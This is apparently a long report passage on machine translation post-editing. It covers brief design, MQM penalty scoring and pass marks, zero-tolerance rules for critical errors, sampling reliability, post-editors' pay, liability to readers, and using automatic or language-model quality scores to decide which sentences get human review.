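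### The case for dropping the two levels

Rico Pérez (2024), in *Re-thinking Machine Translation Post-Editing Guidelines*, argues that the division into light and full post-editing is obsolete. It dates from when companies used machine translation mainly for large volumes of technical documents and had to choose between a translation that gave the gist and one fit to publish. Translators cannot reliably separate essential changes from preferences, so they drift into full post-editing even when asked for a light edit. Neural systems also make fewer of the grammatical errors that a light edit used to leave, but they still omit, add and mistranslate content.

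Rico Pérez also points out that translation tools now show machine output alongside stored human translations, and a translator may edit one sentence from each source and write the next from scratch. It makes little sense to apply a special standard only to the machine-translated sentences.

This last point is a good reason to use one standard throughout a document, but different documents can still need different standards. The argument from fluency is stronger, because light and full edits will look more alike as the raw output improves. Even so, only some buyers will pay for edits that match their own terminology and tone.

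Rico Pérez's replacement has three parts. The first gives information about the job, including the pay, the deadline, the translation system and its expected quality, and the people who will use the result. The second gives information about the text. The third gives instructions for two tasks. In "check", the translator compares the machine translation with the original. In "correct", the translator edits the machine translation until it meets the quality agreed for the job. General instructions apply to every language, and language-specific ones come with examples of typical errors.

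Rico Pérez acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the model. Translators already find some guidelines cumbersome and may not have time to read all this.

Crossley reports that ISO's revision keeps both levels and lets the customer's specifications guide the choice. The contents of the 2026 draft, published by DIN, also include a clause on hybrid processes, so ISO has at least considered the mixed workflow that Rico Pérez describes.

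The two positions are closer than they look, because "correct" in Rico Pérez's model depends on a quality threshold set in advance, and "light" and "full" are names for two such thresholds. Buyers need short names to order and price the work, so it seems best to keep the levels for that purpose and organise the brief itself around "check" and "correct", with the same check at both levels.

### Briefs for language models and their output

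In much of the recent work on post-editing instructions, language models do the editing. *LangMark* (2025), by researchers at Welocalize and Duke University, contains 206,983 short pieces of marketing text, each with a specialised system's translation and a professional linguist's correction. The linguists had glossaries and lists of words to leave untranslated, and they made necessary edits rather than rewriting. Many errors depended on context. For example, one German translation used the word for pitch made from tar where the source meant a business pitch.

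The researchers then asked language models to do the editing. With instructions alone, even the best models struggled to improve on the translations. When the prompt also included 20 similar sentences with approved translations, GPT-4o improved the output in every language except Portuguese. Newer models may need fewer examples, and human reviewers may not respond to examples the same way, but adding a few approved sentences to a reviewer's brief takes little work.

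*Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. One model lists the errors in a translation, and another corrects only those errors, with minimal edits, and records which error each edit addresses. Any further model first checks for remaining errors and stops if there are none. Human reviewers could keep a similar record, at least on their first few jobs. Having to name the error behind each change would make it harder to justify swapping synonyms.

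When a language model does the translating, the buyer can also change the style of the raw output by rewording the prompt. *BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) studies how two ways of prompting a model to translate British editorials into French affect the changes students make. It would be sensible for a brief to name the model and include the prompt, because a freer translation is harder to compare with the original phrase by phrase.

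### A worked brief

Suppose a German pump manufacturer issues a one-page service bulletin. The purchasing department at a company that owns some of its pumps wants to know whether the bulletin concerns the company. Light post-editing is enough for that, because nobody will do maintenance from the translation. The manufacturer also wants an English version for its customers' technicians. That version needs full post-editing and, because of the chemicals involved, a revision.

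Both briefs would begin with the same instructions: "Read each German sentence before the English one. Change the English only if you can name the error. If the German itself is unclear, add a comment and don't guess." Both would also contain this list of errors to fix:

- **Numbers:** any wrong figure, decimal point or unit.
- **Negations and conditions:** any missing, added or misplaced "not", "unless", "only" or "at the latest".
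- **Names:** any wrong or translated name of a person, company or product.
- **Doses:** any wrong amount or substance, or a wrong basis, such as "per litre" for "per tank".
- **Dates:** any wrong or ambiguous date. Write the month as a word.
- **Missing or extra information:** anything that is in only one of the two texts.

The rest of the brief depends on the level:

| | Light | Full |
|---|---|---|
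| Reader and use | Purchasing staff, to see whether the bulletin applies; not for maintenance | Technicians, to carry out the work |
| Terminology | Accept any term that clearly identifies the right thing; use one name for each part or substance | Use the manufacturer's glossary |
| Grammar | Correct it only where a reader could misunderstand | Correct all of it |
| Style | Leave clumsy but clear sentences | Use short, direct instructions |
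| Layout | Correct it only where it affects the meaning, as in a shifted table column | Match the original |

The brief should also include an example of each level. The sentences below are invented and contain more errors than a good system would normally make in a text this short.

| Original | Raw output | Light | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ab dem 03.04.2027 gilt für Pumpen der Baureihe Krone 200 ein neues Wartungsintervall. | From 03/04/2027 a new maintenance interval applies for pumps of the Crown 200 series. | From 3 April 2027 a new maintenance interval applies for pumps of the Krone 200 series. | A new maintenance interval applies to Krone 200 pumps from 3 April 2027. |
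| Das Kühlwasser ist nach 500 Betriebsstunden, spätestens jedoch nach sechs Monaten zu wechseln. | The cooling water is after 500 operating hours to be changed. | The cooling water is after 500 operating hours, but at the latest after six months, to be changed. | Change the cooling water after 500 operating hours or six months, whichever comes first. |
| Dem Kühlwasser 2,5 ml Korrosionsschutzmittel pro Liter zusetzen. | Add to the cooling water 25 ml corrosion protection agent per litre. | Add to the cooling water 2.5 ml corrosion protection agent per litre. | Add 2.5 ml of corrosion inhibitor per litre of cooling water. |
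| Das Mittel nicht mit chlorhaltigen Reinigern mischen. | The agent is to be mixed with chlorine-containing cleaners. | The agent is not to be mixed with chlorine-containing cleaners. | Do not mix the corrosion inhibitor with cleaners that contain chlorine. |

The light version keeps "corrosion protection agent" because purchasing staff will understand it. The full version uses "corrosion inhibitor", the term in the manufacturer's glossary, and repeats it in the last sentence so that a technician who reads only the warning knows which product it refers to.

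## Agreeing the pass mark before work starts

Even with a good brief, reviewers will miss some errors, and the buyer and supplier may disagree about whether the finished text is good enough. They can settle this in advance by agreeing on a pass mark. After delivery, an evaluator compares the text, or a sample of it, with the original, grades each error, adds up the penalty points and checks the score against the pass mark.

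### Turning errors into a score

Translation companies often calculate the score with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the framework behind the error catalogue that Welocalize uses with its clients. An EU-funded project published the first version in 2014. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which covers both human and machine translation.

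MQM's seven broad error categories are much the same as those in Welocalize's catalogue. Each category has subtypes, and users pick the ones they need. "Accuracy" means only that the translation matches the original, so a faithful translation of a false statement counts as accurate.

The evaluator also gives each error a severity, which determines its penalty points:

| Severity | Meaning | Points |
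|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how usable, clear or reliable the text is | 1 |
| Major | Serious effect on how usable, clear or reliable the text is | 5 |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 |

The parties can also weight the categories. They might count accuracy errors double in a contract, or give style a weight of zero in a light edit. For *P* penalty points in *W* words,

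score = 100 − 100 × *P* / *W*

Suppose a 1,000-word text has six minor errors and two major ones, all in categories with a weight of 1. That makes 6 + 10 = 16 penalty points and a score of 98.4.

A pass mark is a limit on penalty points. A mark of 97 allows 30 points per 1,000 words. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translation might allow five points (a mark of 99.5), while a buyer of technical help pages might allow 28 (97.2).

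These scores are hard to interpret because they are all so close to 100, so MQM also has a calibrated scale. The parties choose a number that looks like a pass mark, such as 85, and stretch the scale so that 85 marks the most penalty points they will accept. This makes it easy to see whether a text has passed, but it can mislead anyone comparing different kinds of text. With the limits above, a calibrated score of 90 means about three penalty points per 1,000 words in the legal translation and nearly 19 in the help pages.

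The contract should say how to count repeated errors and whether to take the word count from the original or the translation, since either choice can change the result. If a wrong term appears 40 times, the evaluator might count one major error (5 points) or 40 (200 points). The original and the translation can also differ a lot in length, depending on the languages.

### Why critical errors need a separate rule

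Suppose another 1,000-word text is flawless except for one critical error, an instruction to open a valve under pressure. It gets 25 penalty points and scores 97.5. With a pass mark of 97, both texts pass, although following the second could injure someone.

Raising the mark to 98 would fail the second text, but only because it is short. In a 2,000-word text, the same error would lower the score by 1.25 points, to 98.75, which would pass. A single error lowers the score less in a longer text, however dangerous the error is.

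A heavier weight for critical errors has the same weakness. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) sets 50 penalty points for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one, and divides the total by the number of characters instead of words. If every category has a weight of 1, a single critical error in a sample of 1,500 characters lowers the mark from 100 to 0. In a sample of 3,750 characters, perhaps 600 words, the same error lowers it only to 60, which is still a pass for payment purposes under the European Parliament's *Instructions for Main Contractors* (2026).

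Other schemes use different weights. MQM's default of 1, 5 and 25 is common. The documentation for translate5, a translation tool, uses those weights as its example, and *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) gives 25 points as the general penalty for critical errors such as untranslated text. But *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses 1, 5 and 10, and also attributes its weights to MQM. The next table applies each set to the two example texts, assuming 1,000 words are about 6,000 characters.

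| Weights (minor, major, critical) | Six minor and two major errors | One critical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 25 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| 1, 5, 10 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| 50, 150, 1,500 (per character) | 90 | 75 |

With weights of 1, 5 and 10, the dangerous text gets the better score. Researchers studying how well translations of online comments preserved emotion preferred these weights because they ranked translations most consistently. Consistent ranking is a sensible test for that purpose, but it does not show that the weights would keep a dangerous manual from passing. A contract that requires "an MQM score of 97" should therefore also list the weights.

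The better solution is a zero-tolerance rule, under which any critical error fails the text whatever its score. Lommel and colleagues report that many quality measurement systems already have such a rule.

The rule depends on a good definition of "critical", and the published definitions differ. *Translation services* (2022), ISO's draft standard on evaluating translations, defines a critical error as one that "prevents" the translation from fulfilling its purpose, and a major error as one that "might prevent" it from doing so. The European Parliament's definition is similar. A 200-page manual with one reversed warning still fulfils most of its purpose, so an evaluator could reasonably grade that error as major under either definition. MQM's definition is safer because it includes the risk of serious harm.

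The contract should also give examples of critical errors. The list of dangerous errors in the brief is a good start, but not every wrong number is critical. A wrong page number, unlike a wrong dose that could poison someone, only wastes a minute. The parties could agree that an error is critical if a reader who relied on it could be injured, lose a significant amount of money or lose a legal right.

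Zero tolerance may also tempt an evaluator who doesn't want to fail a good supplier over one word to grade the error as major rather than critical. To guard against this, a second evaluator could grade any serious accuracy error without seeing the first grade.

### What ISO 5060 adds

ISO 5060, *Translation services* (2024), is the published standard on evaluating translations, and it deals only with evaluation by people. It covers human translation, post-edited machine translation and raw machine output, so a buyer can use one method for every review level. As in MQM, evaluators classify errors and assign penalty points.

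The standard offers guidance and no requirements, so the parties still have to choose their own weights and pass mark. In *ISO 5060:2024*, an article for the ATC, Balbo considers this flexibility an advantage, and it suits graded review.

The 2022 draft defines an error as a failure to follow the project's specifications, so a clumsy sentence that the parties agreed to accept carries no penalty. But a supplier may dispute a penalty for anything the specifications leave out, such as an ambiguous date. The draft does count "generally implied" expectations as requirements, so a supplier could hardly defend reversing a warning's meaning by saying that nobody had prohibited it. For less obvious errors, writing the requirement down is safer.

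ISO also separates evaluation, which ends in a rating, from revision. The MQM tutorial *Preliminary Stage* points out that a linguist who only wants to fix the errors can edit the text without classifying them. A buyer with a single important document may therefore be better off paying for a revision than for a score. Scores are more useful to a buyer who orders regularly and wants to compare suppliers or decide how much to pay them.

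### What a sample can show

Skilled evaluators are scarce and expensive, so they usually check only a sample. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the sentences in a large batch contain a critical error, and the evaluator checks *n* sentences picked at random. The chance that one sentence is free of critical errors is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one critical error is therefore

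1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of the sentences have a critical error, an evaluator who checks 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Checking 300 raises the chance to 95%.

By the same formula, an evaluator who checked 300 sentences would have less than a 5% chance of finding no errors if the true error rate were above 1%. A clean sample of 300 therefore indicates, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For a clean sample of 100, the limit is about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of sentences gives the approximate limit.

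This assumes evaluators notice every critical error they read. If they notice only a fraction *s*, the limit becomes about 3 / (*s* × *n*), so it doubles when they miss half.

| Sentences checked, no critical error found | Highest likely rate if evaluators miss nothing | Highest likely rate if they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (about one page) | 17% | 34% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
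| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A clean page is thus very weak evidence. Even if a sample of 300 sentences has no critical errors, a manual of 2,000 sentences could still contain about 20. A buyer who checks only samples cannot enforce zero tolerance for the whole text. It is better to check every sentence where a critical error is plausible, such as warnings and doses, and to sample the rest.

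If the sample contains a critical error, the supplier should recheck the whole text, or at least every passage of the same kind, rather than correct only that sentence. One error in 300 sentences is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.6%.

The formula also assumes that errors occur independently and are equally likely everywhere. Lommel and colleagues acknowledge that neither is true of translations. A tired post-editor may make most of their mistakes in the last chapter, and an evaluator who reads ten consecutive pages from the first chapter will miss all of those. Picking sentences from throughout the text gives a fairer sample, though the evaluator should also see the surrounding sentences because some errors are visible only in context.

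#### How reliable is the score?

Small samples also make the score unreliable. Lommel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a stable score needs more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. Suppose the parties allow two major errors per 1,000 words, and each post-editor makes only major errors, which occur at random. The next table shows how often a sample would give the wrong result.

| Sample | A post-editor who averages one major error per 1,000 words fails | A post-editor who averages four passes |
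|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 8% of the time | 24% of the time |
| 5,000 words | 1.4% of the time | 1.1% of the time |

Evaluators also disagree about individual errors and their severity, which adds to the uncertainty. The American Translators Association uses two graders for its certification exam because each passage is only about 250 words long.

MQM's standard formula may be too lenient on long samples, because it allows seven times as many errors in seven pages as in one. One large buyer told Lommel and colleagues that a single major mistranslation might be enough to fail a one-page sample, but that three or four should fail a seven-page one. Readers become more alert to errors as they meet more of them. Lommel and colleagues therefore propose a curve that allows fewer errors per page as the sample gets longer, and recommend it for samples above about 5,000 words. The tutorial's simpler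 advice is that a mark set for 2,000-word samples works reasonably well for samples of 1,500 to 2,500 words.

Lommel and colleagues recommend statistical quality control for samples below about 250 words, unless the evaluator reads the entire text. Factories use this method to accept or reject large batches based on small samples, and the ISO standard for it contains 94 pages of tables. Its central idea is that every rule for accepting a batch creates two risks: the producer's risk that a good batch fails and the consumer's risk that a bad one passes.

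An evaluator might check 100 sentences and reject the batch if any has a critical error. Under this rule, a good batch, with critical errors in 0.1% of its sentences, would fail 10% of the time, and a bad batch, with critical errors in 2%, would pass 13% of the time. If the evaluator checks 300 sentences instead, the bad batch almost never passes, but the good one fails 26% of the time. The supplier may want a higher price to cover that risk, so the parties should agree on the sample size as well as the pass mark.

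### Who sets the mark

Görög (2014), in *Quantifying and benchmarking quality*, complained that suppliers often chose the weights without asking their customers. Customers now have more say in some schemes, including Welocalize's. According to *What is MQM*, a help page for Smartling's translation platform, customers can set the severity weights and the acceptable number of penalty points, and the software works out the pass mark.

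To set the pass mark, Lommel and colleagues suggest asking how many minor errors would be acceptable in 1,000 words, and then how many major ones. In their example, the answers are ten minor errors and two major ones, each of which gives a limit of 10 points and a pass mark of 99.

The large buyer they quote started from old evaluations, in which evaluators had marked errors but judged by overall impression whether each translation was acceptable. They had rejected some translations with two or three errors and accepted others with 20. The buyer calculated the average number of errors at which a translation became unacceptable and looked for weights that came closest to that threshold. It then tried the weights on new translations, asking evaluators each time whether the result matched their opinion.

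This seems better than picking a round number, because the mark reflects real decisions. But those decisions came from linguists, who may object to ugly sentences that readers would tolerate, and may miss a technical error that a mechanic would notice. A buyer could ask some bilingual readers to judge the same translations.

Clients are poorly placed to judge much of this. Many cannot read the translation, so they can't tell whether it contains errors or how serious they are. Often they are not experts in quality assurance either. Nunziatini and Marg find that clients still tend to buy a process, such as post-editing plus a second check, rather than an agreed level of quality. That may be a reasonable choice for clients who can't verify quality, because it is easier to check that two people worked on a text than that it deserves a score of 98.4.

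A supplier who grades its own work has an obvious reason to be generous. The European Parliament avoids this by evaluating a random sample from every assignment itself. Contractors must remove their names from the files so that the evaluators can be impartial. The consequences are financial:

| Mark | Payment |
|---|---|
| 60 to 100 | Full |
| 30 to 59 | Half |
| 0 to 29 | None |

The Parliament may ask for a corrected version. If that version is acceptable, the Parliament waives the deduction, but the original mark stays on the contractor's record. Contractors have five working days to query a mark. The Parliament decides the outcome, but as the buyer it is hardly neutral, so an independent evaluator would be fairer in a private contract.

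The Parliament's pass mark for payment is also lenient. If every category has a weight of 1, a contractor could make 48 minor errors in 6,000 characters (about 1,000 words) and still be paid in full. MQM's example allows ten. The mark for withholding someone's pay can reasonably be lower than the mark for publishing a text, but a buyer who needs both should set them separately.

### Price, time and pay

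The pass mark affects how much work the post-editor has to do, and so the price and the deadline. Interviewees in a study by Nitzke and colleagues put the discount at 25% on average, but there were only 11 of them and their estimates ranged from 10% to 50%. They were less sure that post-editing saved time. Four thought it took about as long as ordinary translation. Another allowed 20% less time but assumed that nobody could post-edit for more than five hours a day.

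If a supplier passes the whole 25% discount on to a post-editor paid by the word, the post-editor has to finish in 25% less time to earn the same per hour. With a 20% time saving, hourly earnings fall by about 6%, and with no saving they fall by 25%.

Post-editors can make up the difference by checking less carefully. One interviewee had worked for an employer who expected up to 3,000 words a day from translators but up to 10,000 from post-editors, depending on the quality required. At 17 words per sentence and eight hours a day, 10,000 words leaves 49 seconds for each sentence. In that time the post-editor has to read the source sentence and its translation, decide whether anything is wrong and correct it. That may be manageable when most sentences are fine, but not when many contain terms the post-editor has to look up.

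A light edit still requires a full comparison with the original, so its price should fall only by the value of the corrections the post-editor skips. If it falls further, the buyer is in effect paying for less checking, whatever the contract requires. Some suppliers that Nitzke and colleagues interviewed had introduced hourly pay because they could not predict how long post-editing would take. Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, but the buyer no longer knows the cost in advance. As a compromise, the buyer and supplier could time a small part of the job before agreeing on the rate for the rest.

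Translators for the European Commission have made similar complaints. Slator's *Trad 23 Translation Contract* reports on a letter from 30 English-German translators to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Some translators who had worked for the Commission were worried about prices falling during inflation and about higher daily targets that assumed machine translation would save time. The letter asked the Commission to make its contractors pay subcontractors a minimum price per page and a fixed percentage of the contractor's own page price. Thirty people who chose to sign a letter cannot show what post-editors earn on average. But their proposal addresses a real weakness, since a buyer can pay a supplier enough for careful work and not know how much of the money reaches the person doing it.

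Penalties can also encourage haste. The European Parliament deducts 50% for an unjustified late delivery, the same as for a mark between 30 and 59. Its sample invoice shows a 78-page job reduced from €1,170 to €585. A contractor short of time will lose half the fee by finishing the checks late, but may lose nothing by delivering on time with the checks unfinished if the errors fall outside the sample. A smaller deduction for short delays would probably be safer, at least for texts in which an error could hurt someone.

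### The person who never agreed to the mark

The buyer and the supplier negotiate the pass mark, but an error may injure someone else. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Quality Assurance in Translation* (2014) notes that the person who reads a translation is often not the person who deals with the translator. For example, a technician who follows translated instructions to open a valve did not agree to a pass mark of 97 and probably does not know that one exists.

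Later guidance does take readers into account. ASTM (2025) requires written specifications and defines them partly by the end user's needs and expectations. But the buyer still has to report those needs, and the buyer saves money by choosing a lighter review.

The break-even rule shows how much this can matter. In the earlier example, full review cost 40 dollars more than light review and lowered the chance of a serious error by 1.5 percentage points. Suppose such an error would do 10,000 dollars of harm to a technician, and the buyer would have to pay 2,000 of that. Full review prevents 150 dollars of expected harm, so it is worth the extra 40. But it saves the buyer only 30 dollars, so a buyer who considers only its own costs will choose light review, and both parties to the contract may be satisfied with that choice.

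If the buyer were liable for all the harm, or even for 27% of it, full review would become the cheaper choice. But the technician would have to find out that the translation was wrong, prove that it caused the injury and sue a company that can afford to pay. Many people would fail at one of these steps, especially if they can't read the original. Insurance makes payment more likely, and three of the suppliers interviewed by Nitzke and colleagues mentioned having a policy. But it can also make the buyer less careful, unless the insurer insists on a particular level of review. Deductions from the supplier's fee are no substitute, because they can't exceed the price of the job, which may be a few hundred euros.

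The law can instead set a minimum level of review that the parties cannot reduce by agreement. This protects readers before anyone is hurt and does not depend on their ability to sue. But legislators have to define in advance which texts the minimum covers. If the category is too broad, people pay for reviews they don't need, and if it is too narrow, it can leave out a dangerous text.

Readers could also help set the mark. A pump manufacturer could ask technicians which mistakes would put them in danger, and a hospital could ask patients who speak the language. Readers would probably be more useful for drawing up the list of critical errors than for choosing between 97 and 98, since few people have a view on penalty points per 1,000 words. But the buyer would choose which readers to consult and could ignore them. A veto over changes to the list would make them harder to ignore, and a public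 body or a large employer might accept this. For a company translating a manual for customers it has never met, a legal minimum and the threat of liability are more realistic.

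## Using machine quality scores to choose what a person reviews

Quality estimation takes place before anyone reviews the text, whereas an evaluator applies the pass mark afterwards. A program scores every sentence of the raw output, and the organisation uses the scores to decide which sentences a person will read. This can save a lot of work on large jobs, but a seriously wrong sentence that scores well reaches the reader without anyone having looked at it.

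### How a program scores a translation

A quality estimation system uses only the original text and its machine translation. It usually gives each sentence a numerical score. Some systems also mark the words that seem wrong and grade each error as minor or major.

Most of the public evidence comes from competitions, known as shared tasks, at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Italian sentence that means "We don't speak Italian" but is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" A system might score this translation at 25%.

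The meaning of a score depends on the system's training data. Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating post-editing effort*, write that the early WMT competitions involved predicting how much work a post-editor would need to do on a sentence. But the effort needed to fix an error is a poor guide to the harm it could cause. In one of their examples, a review that warns against a product is translated as "Do buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" Like the valve instruction, it can be corrected just by adding "not", so a program that predicted effort perfectly would rate it as nearly fine.

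Newer systems predict people's ratings of quality instead. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* how Google used data from earlier WMT competitions to train one model to predict such ratings and another to mark errors. Marked errors can also show post-editors where to look. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 42 professionals in *QE4PE*.

A general-purpose language model can do the same job without special training if it is prompted to act as a "judge". Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, prompt one model three times. The accuracy prompt contains the original and the translation. The fluency prompt contains only the translation, and the consistency prompt contains the whole translated document, to find names and terms that change within it. The model rates each error from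 1 (a slight change of wording) to 4 (a substantial distortion), and a program adds up the ratings as penalties. A passage with errors rated 2, 1 and 3 scores −6, and a passage with no errors scores 0.

Adding up ratings, like adding up penalty points, can make several minor errors outweigh a serious one. Five slight changes of wording score −5, while a warning whose meaning has been reversed might score only −4. A scheme that uses such a judge should send every passage with an error rated 3 or 4 to a person, whatever the total.

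### From a score to a review level

The simplest scheme has two cut-offs. On a scale of 0 to 100, sentences scoring above 90 might get no review, those from 60 to 90 light review, and those below 60 full review.

This is easy to automate, but it repeats the mistake with the Spanish and Finnish comments, because the score measures only the raw output. A warning that scores 95 still needs full review. It is safer to set the level of review by what the text is for, and to use the score only to choose which sentences a person checks in less risky texts.

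Even a single cut-off is hard to choose. *Translate Smart, not Hard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing one by ranking the sentences in a batch and sending the worst ones on, up to a fixed budget. In the experiment, a small model translated everything, and the lowest-scoring sentences went to a model about ten times larger. Once the large model handled 30% to 50% of the sentences, human raters found no significant difference between the combined output and the large model's own. In automatic tests, picking sentences by length, or by the small model's own confidence, worked about as well as picking at random.

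The researchers measured average quality, though, which a few dangerous errors would hardly change. They also sent sentences to a bigger model rather than to a person. A fixed budget means the same amount of review whether a batch contains 20 serious errors or 2,000.

### A worked example

Suppose a job has 10,000 sentences, of which 200 are seriously wrong. The program flags 3,000 sentences for review, including 160 of the bad ones, and the reviewers fix 120 of those. Eighty serious errors remain, 40 that the reviewers read but missed and 40 that nobody reviewed.

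The next table compares this with other ways of using the same reviewers, who fix three quarters of the serious errors they read.

| Scheme | Sentences read | Serious errors fixed | Serious errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 3,000 sentences picked at random | 3,000 | 45 | 155 |
| 3,000 sentences picked by score | 3,000 | 120 | 80 |
| Review of everything | 10,000 | 150 | 50 |

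Picking by score is far better than picking at random, and it gets most of the benefit of reviewing everything for 30% of the reading. It is still far from safe. If the program flags a share *g* of the serious errors and the reviewers fix a share *r* of those, the share left is 1 − *g* × *r*, which here is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40%. Making the program perfect would still leave 50 errors, and making the reviewers perfect instead would leave 40.

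The reviewed sentences also end up with a higher rate of serious errors than the unreviewed ones, 40 in 3,000 (1.3%) against 40 in 7,000 (0.6%). Someone who compared the two groups afterwards might conclude that review was useless, when in fact the program had given the reviewers the worst sentences.

### How well current systems find serious errors

Translation systems still make many errors for such a program to find. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that annotators in WMT's 2026 human evaluation marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems and graded 49.1% of those errors major.

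Programs are bad at locating errors exactly. Lavie and colleagues compared the characters each program marked as errors with those a human annotator marked. They used F1, a score that is high only if a program marks most of the errors and little correct text. The best program averaged 13.5%, while a second human annotator averaged 47.5%. The humans also disagreed a good deal, and the second annotator scored only 12% for English into Japanese.

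Routing is easier, because the program only has to pick the right sentence. A more relevant test was whether scores could identify catastrophic translations, those a human annotator rated below 10 out of 100. The table gives F1 for this task. The last column is for a program that is given only the original text.

| English into | Second human annotator | Best program | Program that sees only the original |
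|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 76% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 26% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% | 14% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 13% |

The Arabic result is less impressive than it looks because many of those translations were in the wrong dialect, so a program could do well by flagging nearly everything. For Russian, neither people nor programs identified the catastrophes reliably. All the programs' figures are also best cases, because the researchers picked each cut-off after seeing the human ratings.

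Tests with planted errors can overstate a program's accuracy even more. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) asked language models whether English-German translations contained a serious change of meaning. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.95 on a partly synthetic set but only 0.33 on a 2021 WMT set with subtler errors. Further training raised the score of the smaller GPT-4o mini on the WMT set from 0.30 to 0.51. Newer models probably do better, but buyers should still test a program on real errors from their own texts.

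The most encouraging result concerns Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) used three language models to translate 15,493 passages into English and a panel of stronger models to score the results. In a sample of 3,000, reviewing the riskiest 10% would have caught 81.6% of the major errors. Language models also decided which errors were major, with the help of a published translation, so the figure may partly reflect agreement among models. But the panel's scores were still the best signal when Metzger personally judged 500 translations.

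The 2026 conference tested the routing decision directly with a new task (WMT26, 2026), in which programs look for passages that people can use "without further human intervention". A passage counts as error-free if human annotators give it at least 85 out of 100 and mark no errors. The organisers' findings on that year's evaluation tasks, listed in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". If they are, organisations with confidential texts would benefit, because they can run a compact open model on their own computers.

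### Setting the cut-off from the harm of a missed error

WMT26 ranks the programs in this task by MCC, which is reasonable for a competition, but MCC doesn't reflect how much harm a missed error does. The program in the worked example has an MCC of only 0.16 because most of its 3,000 flags are false alarms. If a stricter cut-off flagged just 200 sentences, 80 of them seriously wrong, the MCC would rise to 0.39, but the same reviewers would leave 140 serious errors instead of 80.

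The break-even rule for whole texts gives a better cut-off. If *p* is the chance that a sentence is seriously wrong, *r* the chance that a reviewer fixes it, *H* the harm it would do and *c* the cost of reviewing it, a person should review the sentence when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*

Suppose reviewing a sentence costs 50 cents. The 3,000 flagged sentences cost $1,500 to review, or $12.50 for each of the 120 errors fixed. Reviewing the other 7,000 would cost $3,500 and fix 30 of the 40 errors there, at about $117 each. So the program is worth using if a serious error does between $12.50 and $117 of harm. If an error does less harm than that, review isn't worth its cost, and if it does more, a person should review every sentence.

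The upper limit is probably a little low, because the errors that the program misses are likely to be in fluent, plausible sentences, where people also miss errors more often. If reviewers fixed only half of those 40 errors, the limit would be 175 dollars. Even so, many errors in manuals and contracts would do far more than 175 dollars of harm.

To apply the rule, an organisation has to estimate the chance of a serious error from a sentence's score. It can group sentences into bands by score, have bilingual people check a random sample from each band, and count the serious errors. This method works only for errors that would do little harm. If an error would do 10,000 dollars of harm, skipping review makes sense only when the chance of that error is below 1 in 15,000. By the sampling arithmetic for pass marks, an organisation would have to check about 45,000 sentences and find no serious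 errors to show that the chance is this low. Few organisations will check so many, so passages where an error could do this much harm should go to full review without being scored.

A cut-off can also stop working when the judge's prompt or the source of the scores changes. In *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a study of classical translation, adding three examples to a judge's prompt changed its scores so much that they correlated at only 0.47 with the old ones. WMT26 warns participants not to apply its cut-off of 85 to scores from other sources without checking. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026), a WMT26 entry, allowed for this by favouring prompts whose results changed little when the cut-off moved, even if their best result was slightly lower. That is a sensible choice for any organisation that can't recheck its cut-off often.

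### Rare languages, new subjects and shared blind spots

The same score can indicate different levels of quality in different languages. *XQ-MEval* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting scores so that their distributions match across languages. Without a correction like this, a single cut-off may flag half the sentences in one language and almost none in another.

The adjustment requires human ratings, which are scarcest for the languages where they are most needed. Garland and Berger had none for Northern Sámi, a language neither of them speaks. They took 2,000 passages, treated half as correct and damaged the rest with random punctuation errors, missing or extra words and bits of the original text. They acknowledge that this is far from real data. A good translation system would seldom make such errors, so a program that finds them all may still miss an error such as a wrong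 dose.

Some failures in rare languages are simple but easy to overlook. At WMT in 2025, systems produced Serbian in the Latin script when the task required Cyrillic, and the automatic filter that chose systems for human evaluation did not exclude them. A program that identifies languages and scripts could easily catch this error, and a comparison of lengths could catch a missing paragraph. Both checks are worth running before computing any quality score.

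New subject matter can cause false alarms as well as missed errors. When Kim and colleagues tried their judge on transcripts of speech, it marked "um" and "uh" as translation errors until they added a rule to ignore them. Metzger found that translations of rare, less formulaic passages failed more often, but that rarity alone did not predict many of the errors. An organisation starting on a new subject should therefore have people read everything until it has enough checked sentences to set a new cut-off.

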